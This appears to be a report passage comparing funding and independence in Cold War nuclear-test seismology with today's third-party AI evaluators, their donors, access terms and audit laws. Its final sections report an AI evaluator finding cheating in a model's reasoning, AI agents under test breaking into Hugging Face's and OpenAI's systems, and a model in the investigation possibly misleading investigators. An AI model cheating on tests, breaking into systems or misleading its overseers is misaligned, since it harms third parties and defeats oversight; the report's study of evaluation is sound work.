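Some in the US government favored seismic stations inside the Soviet Union. In July 1986 a report to Congress from several agencies listed them as a possible area of cooperation. A year later, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations, which would have continued the council's work under government control. The Soviets gave every sign of being willing, but the White House refused. That year Robert Barker told senators that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet yields.

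In June 1988 the administration went further, telling a House committee that setting up seismic stations on Soviet territory and comparing their data with CORRTEX measurements would serve "no practical purpose." It also complained that there was too little data to support seismologists' claims about the accuracy of their yield estimates. Calibrating a test site requires both seismic data and a known yield. The comparison would have supplied both, because CORRTEX would have measured the yield.

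In April 1988 the government's own Geological Survey and IRIS, a consortium of American universities, had set up a similar project with the Soviet Academy, the Joint Seismic Program. The council's stations had shown IRIS that the Soviets would now accept such instruments. By 1993 the program had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union and planned to have about 20, while a comparable number in the United States sent data to Russia. This exchange was probably more secure than the council's arrangement because each side would lose data by ending it.

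Van der Vink worked for IRIS and Paine for the council, the organizations that had negotiated the two agreements. Their account is a good source for the dates and terms, but a weaker one for their claim that the administration was deliberately limiting the collection of data that could prove it wrong.

### An earthquake under the Kara Sea

On August 16, 1997, seismometers in northern Europe recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its remaining nuclear test site. Russia and the United States had both signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the year before. The fullest account of what followed is by Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*:

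- **August 21:** Frode Ringdal, the director of the Norwegian seismological center NORSAR, sent a long fax to Ralph Alewine, who ran the Pentagon's Nuclear Treaty Programs Office. Ringdal wrote that the event was "quite confidently located offshore" and at least 100 kilometers from the test site.
- **August 28:** The *Washington Times* reported that Russia was suspected of nuclear testing. Pentagon officials said that the first data had given them "high confidence" of a nuclear explosion of 100 to 1,000 tons. Alewine was the only scientist the article quoted by name.
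- **September 4:** AFTAC finished a classified study that put the event at sea, about 130 kilometers from the test site. The Associated Press reported its findings in the middle of the month.
- **September 22:** President Clinton told the United Nations that he would submit the treaty to the Senate. Senior officials were still saying that the event might have been either an explosion or an earthquake.

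Satellite photographs had also raised suspicion, because they showed trucks and other activity at the test site like that seen before past nuclear tests. Russian officials said they were preparing "subcritical" experiments, which use chemical explosives to blow apart nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. The treaty allows these, and the United States carried out two of its own that year. Sykes thought someone expecting a test had seen a small earthquake and jumped to a conclusion. He had to piece this together from press reports and unclassified data, because the government kept the role of the CIA and other intelligence agencies secret.

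The seismic records were much easier to get. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent*, a seismologist describes how several university scientists collected data from open stations in Norway, Finland and Russia, as anyone with an internet connection could. They faxed one another seismograms of the new event and of earlier explosions and earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya, and compared them.

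They looked first at the location. With only one or two stations, the possible area of the event covered much of Novaya Zemlya and the sea around it, so a hurried analyst could have placed it at the test site. As they added stations, the area shrank and moved off the east coast into the Kara Sea.

The waves also looked unlike those from an explosion. Explosions mostly produce compressional (P) waves, while earthquakes usually produce proportionally stronger shear (S) waves. The best way to use this difference is to compare a new event with known explosions recorded at the same station, because the rock along the path affects both kinds of wave.

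The obvious station for comparing the 1997 event's S and P waves was an array in northern Norway, but a power surge had disabled it. Seismologists turned to KEVO, a nearby Finnish station that was not part of the treaty's monitoring system but had recorded three earlier nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya. The S waves from the 1997 event were larger relative to the P waves than those from any of the three explosions. British seismologists found the same at KEVO and at another Finnish station. Paul Richards and his Columbia colleague Kim measured the ratio at a range of frequencies and agreed.

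The initial estimate of the event's size was too high. The treaty's data center gave a magnitude of 3.9, averaged from two stations without correcting for the unusually strong waves that Scandinavian stations tend to record from that direction. Sykes compared the event with a nearby earthquake from 1986, for which other seismologists had made the correction, and got 3.25. The uncorrected figure therefore overstated the strength of the waves by a factor of about four and a half. If the event had been a nuclear explosion in rock at Novaya Zemlya, its yield would have been about 50 tons, half the lower figure in the newspaper.

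The *Washington Times* also reported that the event had a depth of zero, a value analysts had set by convention because there were no stations close by to measure it. The figure seemed to rule out an earthquake under the sea, but an event anywhere in the top 30 kilometers or so of the Earth would probably have fitted the data.

The university seismologists did not need secret data for any of this, but much of the data they used depended on military money. The Norwegian government and the US Defense Department funded NORSAR, and the department had also paid for arrays elsewhere in Norway and in Finland, Germany and Spitsbergen. Data from instruments the Pentagon had helped to build showed that its officials were wrong. The director of an institute it helped to fund had warned it of the error within five days, but the story still appeared a week later. AFTAC's study reached much the same conclusion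 but was secret, so the open records mattered because they let people outside the government contradict the story in public.

Seismologists might have had reason to keep quiet because, according to Sykes, Alewine's office had gained control of most of the money for research on verifying the treaty. Sykes still accused Alewine by name of giving the press out-of-date and misleading information, and Richards worked on the analysis though he had long received government grants. Sykes was a senior professor who had been writing about test bans for more than thirty years. A younger seismologist who needed the next grant might have published the same seismograms without mentioning Alewine.

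Sykes believed that the leakers mainly wanted to make the treaty look unverifiable. Two days after its first article, the *Washington Times* did say that the suspected test raised new questions about verification. But Sykes wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, and he had no direct evidence of what the leakers intended. The *Los Angeles Times* article gives a simpler explanation, that an early assessment was mistaken.

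Sykes counted five small events near Novaya Zemlya since 1986. All five turned out to be earthquakes, but Defense Department officials had called four of them suspicious or uncertain. Analysts paid to catch violations will and should raise some false alarms, but the same mistakes recurred, and officials were slow to withdraw them. British seismologists did better with less money. In 1989 three of them showed that the 1986 event was 24 kilometers deep, while the deepest underground nuclear explosion had been at about 4 kilometers.

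The seismologists were right about the earthquake, but the Senate still rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, says the senators' concerns included the difficulty of verifying a ban in Russia and China.

### The signals from Lop Nor

Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, made the American accusation against China at a disarmament conference in Geneva on February 6, 2026. He alleged that China had conducted a test on June 22, 2020, had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide its activity. Seismologists could hope to check only the June 22 claim, since it was the only one with a date.

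On February 17, his colleague Christopher Yeaw cited a magnitude of 2.75, recorded at a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometers from Lop Nor, China's main test site, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw also said he had looked at additional data. He declined to tell NPR whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings.

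Outside seismologists were less sure. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR that the balance of P and S waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from one station, so it could still have been natural. Two days later NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation because earthquakes can produce a similar pattern, particularly when the observations come from only one good station. The same method had identified the 1997 earthquake, but seismologists then had records from several stations and could see that they agreed.

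Seismologists can say more about an event if it is large and they have other events to compare it with. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event close to the Chinese test site looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. China's last ten documented tests had magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), so the 2022 event was nearly as large as the smallest of them. The smallest test produced waves about 140 times as large as those from the 2020 event.

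| Event | Magnitude | Records | Seismologists' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novaya Zemlya, 1997 | about 3.3 | open stations in several countries | earthquake |
| Lop Nor, 2022 | 4.8 | stations across central Asia | more like an earthquake |
| Lop Nor, 2020 | 2.75 | mainly one station | could be either |

Some experts took the accusation more seriously. One of them, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies China's nuclear weapons, told NPR that it fitted the recent construction at Lop Nor and might rest on secret intelligence. His guess about intelligence is reasonable, but nobody outside the government can check it. The construction alone is weak evidence, since SWP notes similar work at the American and Russian test sites. In 1997, activity at a test site helped convince officials that an earthquake was a bomb.

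SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but interprets the signals more confidently than NORSAR does. It argues that the two events twelve seconds apart could be an explosion in a cavity followed by the cavity's collapse. If so, both signals should come from the same place, but the coordinates CTBTO published for them are about 60 kilometers apart. That distance gives SWP's explanation no support, though it doesn't disprove it, because weak signals are hard to locate and the true positions could be much closer together.

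SWP's argument about yield is also partly circular. It starts with a State Department estimate that the event was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT. A cavity in hard rock might reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the real yield would have been 200 to 400 tons, which SWP considers too large for an experiment the treaty allows. But this calculation assumes that China muffled an explosion in a cavity. Without that assumption, 10 tons of ordinary explosives could also have produced the signal.

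The best-documented attempt to find more in the records is Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026). He used waveform cross-correlation, in which a computer searches records for the same shape as the seismogram of a known event. Because it looks for a particular shape instead of a sudden rise in energy, it can detect signals about a tenth as strong as those the usual methods detect. Kitov had only the date from news reports and did not know which time zone it referred to, so he searched three days of data from the treaty's monitoring system for events in an area roughly 750 kilometers across.

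The computer found 30 possible events, including 12 on June 22. Analysts had not reviewed any of them, and Kitov did not identify any as a test. Most fell at times of day that suggested mining and other industrial work. Analysts at the treaty's data center had already listed only one event on June 22, which Kitov thought was too strong to mistake for the alleged test. His search shows that a date and a magnitude are not much help to an outsider, because small signals are common in that region. The American government could have made checking easier by giving the exact time when it made the accusation. The CTBTO gave the time eleven days later.

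Because Yeaw refused to discuss other intelligence, outside scientists were in the same position as seismologists without clearances during the Cold War. SWP thinks the United States could help by disclosing more, but accepts that it may need to protect its sources. The United States has an interest in the outcome. President Trump said in October 2025 that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and the Arms Control Association reports that DiNanno mentioned this just before he made his allegation. China said the United States was inventing a pretext. China has an obvious interest too, and it could have released its own seismic records from near the site.

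The organizations that declined to take a side were not financially independent of the two governments either. Both China and the United States contribute to CTBTO's budget, though in August 2026 SWP said the American contribution for the year was still pending. NORSAR had received American defense money in the 1990s. If its 2026 statement had been based on funding, one would expect it to have supported Yeaw. Instead, NORSAR said that the signal looked somewhat like an explosion but that this was not enough to prove a test, which was awkward for both sides.

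Studying another country's tests can carry risks unrelated to grants. In *Američkom seizmologu prijeti smrtna kazna u Kini* ("American seismologist faces the death penalty in China"), Novak (2026) reported in July that China had accused Youlin Chen, an American seismologist, of spying. If convicted, he could be sentenced to life in prison or death. The case apparently involves his work on North Korean tests, not Lop Nor, but other seismologists may now hesitate to travel to China or work with colleagues there.

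More data on small explosions is coming, but again from a government. On September 30, 2026, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reports that the aim was to better detect low-yield nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with the kind of testing the United States says China is hiding.

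Sykes had suggested a more open version of this in 1997. He wanted the United States, Russia and China to set off announced chemical explosions of 20 to 50 tons at their test sites, with foreign observers present, so that everyone could calibrate their instruments. Dando thought that if an unmuffled explosion caused the 2020 signal, its yield was perhaps tens of tons. One of the explosions Sykes proposed, if carried out at Lop Nor, would have given seismologists a known blast of about that size to compare with the signal.

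## Who pays the people who check AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems do much of their own safety testing. Third-party evaluators are outside organizations that test these systems or audit the developers' safety claims. Some charge the developer a fee, some rely on donations, and a few belong to governments. Most need access to the system, which usually only the developer can give them.

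### Fees, free access and donations

Testing an AI system can mean running it thousands of times, and developers normally charge for use by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, takes no money from AI companies and no compensation for assessing the risks of their systems, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. A developer therefore cannot cut METR's salaries, but it could withdraw the free tokens, which could leave METR to pay a large bill or do less research.

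METR has become stricter about whose donations it accepts. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once described a policy that allowed donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of METR's funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). METR now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office.

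Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive the people overseeing them, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks clients for a fair market price. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in that developer's evaluation.

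These rules deal well with the crudest kind of influence, but a developer that dislikes a harsh report can still pay for it in full and hire another evaluator next time. University seismologists had the same worry about renewing their contracts, but panels of other seismologists ranked their proposals, whereas a developer can choose an evaluator without asking anyone.

In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) reports that it has raised money from investors and is building tools to monitor AI agents, which it will offer first to companies that develop or use the most advanced agents. Apollo could end up evaluating a developer while trying to sell it a product. Accounting firms similarly used to sell consulting to companies they audited, but Congress banned many kinds of it in 2002 in response to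 the Enron scandal. Apollo keeps its product team separate and has reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders. That director can put the mission first, but the other two could presumably outvote him.

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses and hacking ability, is more like an ordinary business. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that the company had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia had also invested in OpenAI, one of the developers whose systems Irregular tests.

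The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that wants outside audits to become universal, according to its co-founder Miles Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*. It accepts free computing credits from the leading developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff for two years. One donor was the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems and would probably gain customers if audits became routine.

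Donors can be unreliable even when they don't object to the findings. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, has received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how Redwood's revenue almost disappeared from one year to the next. This might have been a deliberate decision or just the end of a grant. Seismologists also lost support without having displeased anyone when ARPA's seismology budget fell steeply in the 1970s.

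Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. Developers cannot cut these budgets, although ministers and members of Congress can. Some of the public money goes to private evaluators. The British institute has supported METR and hired Apollo Research to develop tests for deception.

### Donors with shares and staff who change sides

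Some of the evaluators' donors have invested in the companies that the evaluators check. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded a 2025 grant of $548,000 to METR, including $428,000 in matching funds (Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*). When the AI developer Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which has supported AVERI and Redwood. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it also gave Apollo $2,178,700 (Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*). Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, supports METR.

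A donor who invested in Anthropic would probably lose money if an evaluator found its systems too dangerous to sell, and might make some if the evaluator found the same about OpenAI's, though early investors may have since sold their shares or given them away. These donors also fund safety research because they worry about AI, which creates an opposite incentive, since an evaluator who keeps finding AI systems harmless weakens the case for the next grant. Charles Archambeau noticed a similar incentive among seismologists, who were in no hurry to announce that they had solved the detection problem. None of this is evidence that a donor has changed a finding.

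Relying on a few donors is a more definite problem. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI and tests new systems, lists its larger donations in *Funders*. Coefficient Giving has provided about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $47.8 million is about 96 percent of the total value of donations for which Epoch gives an amount. The Defense Department provided a smaller share of the funding for university earthquake research, roughly 61 to 81 percent in 1971. This comparison overstates the difference a little, because the 96 percent leaves out fees that Epoch earns but does not disclose. But if one foundation supports several evaluators, they are less independent of each other than they appear.

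Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it stands to gain if the industry does well. It discloses this and says the gains would give it more money when its work matters most.

People also move between developers and evaluators. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI for seven years and left in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit in which METR began, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The field is small, as seismology was when the Berkner panel met, and an evaluator who has never worked at a developer may not know what to look for. But a former employee may still own shares, which Apollo's rule about financial interests covers. One who hopes to return also has a reason to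 soften criticism, and the rule doesn't address that.

### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. The answers had to stay secret because an AI system trained on them could get a high score without being good at mathematics. Epoch asked the mathematicians to sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email.

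On December 20 OpenAI announced a new system, o3, and said it had scored just over 25 percent on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI in a revised version of its paper for its support in creating the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

The following month an Epoch contractor published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post complaining that many of the people who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for the project or that it could see their work. The contractor thought most outsiders had believed that Epoch would keep the problems fully private and run all the tests itself.

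Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not all, that an AI company was helping to pay, and had not said which company. He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train its systems on the problems, but only verbally.

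Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the terms in more detail. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned all of them, and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's system and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract had never stopped Epoch from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch was responsible for at least that omission.

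Several people were not satisfied with the verbal agreement. One contributor doubted that even a written agreement would help, since it was hard to see how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept to it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many small experimental systems on them and keeping whichever changes raised the score. Its competitors could not do this. One commenter objected only that Epoch had concealed the money and OpenAI's access to the solutions.

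Besiroglu wrote as if the 50 reserved problems already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said that his team was still preparing them. He personally believed the 25 percent score but said that Epoch could not vouch for it yet. OpenAI had therefore announced a record on a test that it had paid for and run itself, and nobody outside the company had verified the result.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored only about 10 percent. This did not show that the earlier score was false, because the December system was a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed. But Epoch published a figure that was awkward for its sponsor. Its contract allowed this, although it restricted what Epoch could say about the sponsor.

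Epoch's position before December 2024 was close to that of Dahl, the imaginary observatory director who seems neutral because nobody knows a government pays him. Disclosing its funding might have put off some contributors, but those who stayed would have had little to complain about.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry money and access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. It still takes money from developers. Its list of funders records work for Google DeepMind and xAI, and two FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026. Epoch now states on the FrontierMath page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

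In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems. OpenAI may have paid for some of the checking, since one of Epoch's two projects for OpenAI that year was an audit of the benchmark's data. The errors were probably a bigger threat to the accuracy of earlier scores than the sponsorship was, although they drew much less anger.

### Who hires the auditor under the new rules

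In May 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). The governor signed it in July, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

The audit rule applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train systems with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act (Cooley, 2026). The auditor and the developer may not have financial interests in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). These restrictions resemble Apollo's and have the same gap, because the developer still chooses the auditor and can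 replace it the next year.

In July 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress introduced a federal bill with similar audits (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the largest developers, probably about five companies, would also have to retain a licensed verification organization for continuing assessment. Developers would still hire their own auditors, but licensing would help if the government were willing to revoke licenses, because an auditor that was lenient to keep one client would risk losing all of them.

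California legislators had considered related ideas a year earlier. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection from lawsuits. The bodies would have competed for developers' business, which might have tempted them to set easy standards. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. In their 2025 forms, neither bill would have made the state choose or pay the auditor.

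On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The Associated Press called this self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the companies will presumably pick and pay their own auditors. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which may be the appointment he meant.

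### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the normal system, each factory hired a private auditor from a state-certified list, and the auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the regulator.

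Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They left 240 under the normal system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made several changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory could not reward or punish them.
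- Other inspectors returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The researchers also had inspectors repeat measurements at factories under the normal system, to find out how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce.

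Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditing firms that worked in both groups were more truthful where the factory was not paying them. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 of a standard deviation, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones, whose owners had apparently been relying on the auditors to hide it.

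This is much better evidence on payment than anything in the history of seismology, because the factories that kept the old system were chosen at random. But it does not show how much each change mattered. The auditors knew that somebody might repeat their measurements, and that alone could have made many of them more careful. A government that copied only the random assignment and central payment might get a smaller improvement.

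Repeating the measurements would be harder with AI, because two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a system is dangerous, whereas a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Random assignment also needs a good supply of qualified auditors, and few organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI systems. The AI evaluators with the strongest reputations have more to lose from a false report than a small environmental auditor, so there is no reason to expect anything like Gujarat's level of dishonesty.

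Central payment looks more practical. Illinois already makes large developers pay the state the cost of administering its law, and it could collect auditors' fees the same way. An agency could then choose the auditor even if there were only three or four candidates.

### How these sponsors differ from Vela Uniform's

The United States funded Vela Uniform to check on the Soviet Union, whereas an AI developer that pays its evaluator is funding a check on itself. The Cold War equivalent would have been Moscow paying Lynn Sykes to estimate the yields of Soviet bombs, and Washington would have ignored his estimates.

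The likely errors differ too:

| Who pays | Position in the dispute | Error to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, through Vela Uniform | part of the government checking another country | false alarms, or too much doubt about monitoring |
| AI developer, through fees | the party being checked | missed or understated dangers |
| Donor who fears AI | outsider with a strong opinion | exaggerated dangers |
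| Donor with shares in a developer | part owner of a party being checked | leniency toward that developer, or harshness toward its rivals |
| Government | regulator, customer and sometimes competitor | depends on which role matters most at the time |

University seismologists published unwelcome findings while funded by defense grants. This is only weakly reassuring about evaluators paid by AI developers, because the Defense Department needed good monitoring. A developer may also want to know about dangers in its own system, since an accident would be expensive, but it has less reason to want everyone else to know. Research on drug trials is more relevant, because a drug company that sponsors a trial of its own product is in nearly the same position as a developer that pays its evaluators.

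The Natural Resources Defense Council's stations in Kazakhstan are a closer Cold War parallel to METR's arrangement. They were privately funded and needed Soviet permission to operate. METR likewise has its own donors and depends on developers for access, but the free tokens developers give it are also worth money.

AFTAC resembles the government institutes in that both do technical work for a state that has to decide what to do about the results. But AFTAC monitored a rival state's weapons, whereas the US government is a customer of some of the AI developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If the Commerce Department's center found that one of their systems was too dangerous to use, it would be giving bad news to another part of its own government.

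The US government also wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and its own laboratories build some AI systems and compete with the companies for engineers. An official who wants American companies to win might prefer a lenient report on OpenAI and a harsh one on a Chinese developer, while a laboratory director with a rival system might welcome bad news about both. The British institute has less at stake when it tests an American system, although the British government hopes AI companies will invest in the country.

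## What AI evaluators may see and publish

METR takes no money from AI companies, but its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a warning about independence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the evaluation before publication (METR, 2026). METR therefore lacked freedom to speak, in the sense this report uses for seismologists, even if OpenAI asked for no changes. It also lacked independent access, because only OpenAI could supply some of the versions it tested.

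A communications department looks after the company's reputation, while the security reviewers who read seismologists' articles look for secrets. The department's involvement makes OpenAI's review harder to defend as only a check for trade secrets, though it doesn't show that OpenAI softened anything.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how deeply an evaluator can look into a system. Anyone with an account can test the public product. But if it refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse, or has a separate filter that blocks the answer. The findings also come too late to affect the decision to release the product.

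Developers can give evaluators earlier access and a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for METR. Testing that version shows what the system could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Evaluators may also see the raw reasoning that many systems write out before answering. In 2025 METR had an AI system review the reasoning of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI system. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing badly on purpose, and also turned up many cases of cheating.

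Deeper access includes the probabilities behind each answer. A system usually picks each token at random from a list of candidates, each with its own probability, so the probability of a whole answer of n tokens is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a system gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only read its answers needs about 30,000 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If she can see the system's probabilities, she can calculate how likely that answer is directly. She still has to think of the answer first, and dangerous advice can take many forms.

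At the deepest level of access, evaluators can examine and alter the system's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). They may find skills or habits that questioning the system had not revealed. They can do this work on the developer's premises or through a connection to its servers, without taking a copy away.

Some safety claims are about the company as well as the system, and checking them requires internal records.

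| What the evaluator can see | A claim she can test | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | it refuses dangerous requests | what it could do without safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | it lacks a dangerous skill | that it was really trying |
| Raw reasoning | it did not openly plan to cheat | that the written reasoning is complete |
| Probabilities and internal workings | it has no hidden dangerous behavior | that the company uses this same version |
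| Training and company records | the company followed its safety rules | that the records are complete |

Evaluators sometimes settle for a developer's written assurance. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions for METR's work on GPT-5. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI also told METR that the evaluators' findings did not contradict the company's internal results. These assurances have some value because a false statement could embarrass the company later. But METR could not check them against the internal results, much as seismologists without clearances could not check an official yield against AFTAC's records.

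Evaluators also need enough time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough to run existing tests but usually not to design new ones.

Even complete access would leave some doubt about how a system will behave in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to get results that generalize much beyond the test settings. An auditor might therefore establish exactly what a company did and still not know whether its system was safe.

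### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigate. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

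The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI gave them roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning, and set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13. Their scope excluded a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat.

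OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, apart from the cuts they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers could see where many of the gaps were but had to trust the investigators about how much the gaps mattered.

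METR also admitted to a conflict of interest of its own. Its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgment as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stood by their main conclusions. METR's account is better evidence than Charles Archambeau's explanation of why other seismologists kept quiet, because METR described its own motives while he had to guess at theirs. The account also shows that a group can refuse a developer's money and still worry about losing access.

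To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators took 100 messages the agents had sent one another and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity. This was sensible, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test did not provide the independent check that a seismologist can get by comparing one station's records with another country's.

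The three investigators could not read all this material in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. That system had supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set. But The Decoder reports that METR wants future inquiries to determine whether particular training runs caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

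### Government testers who need an invitation

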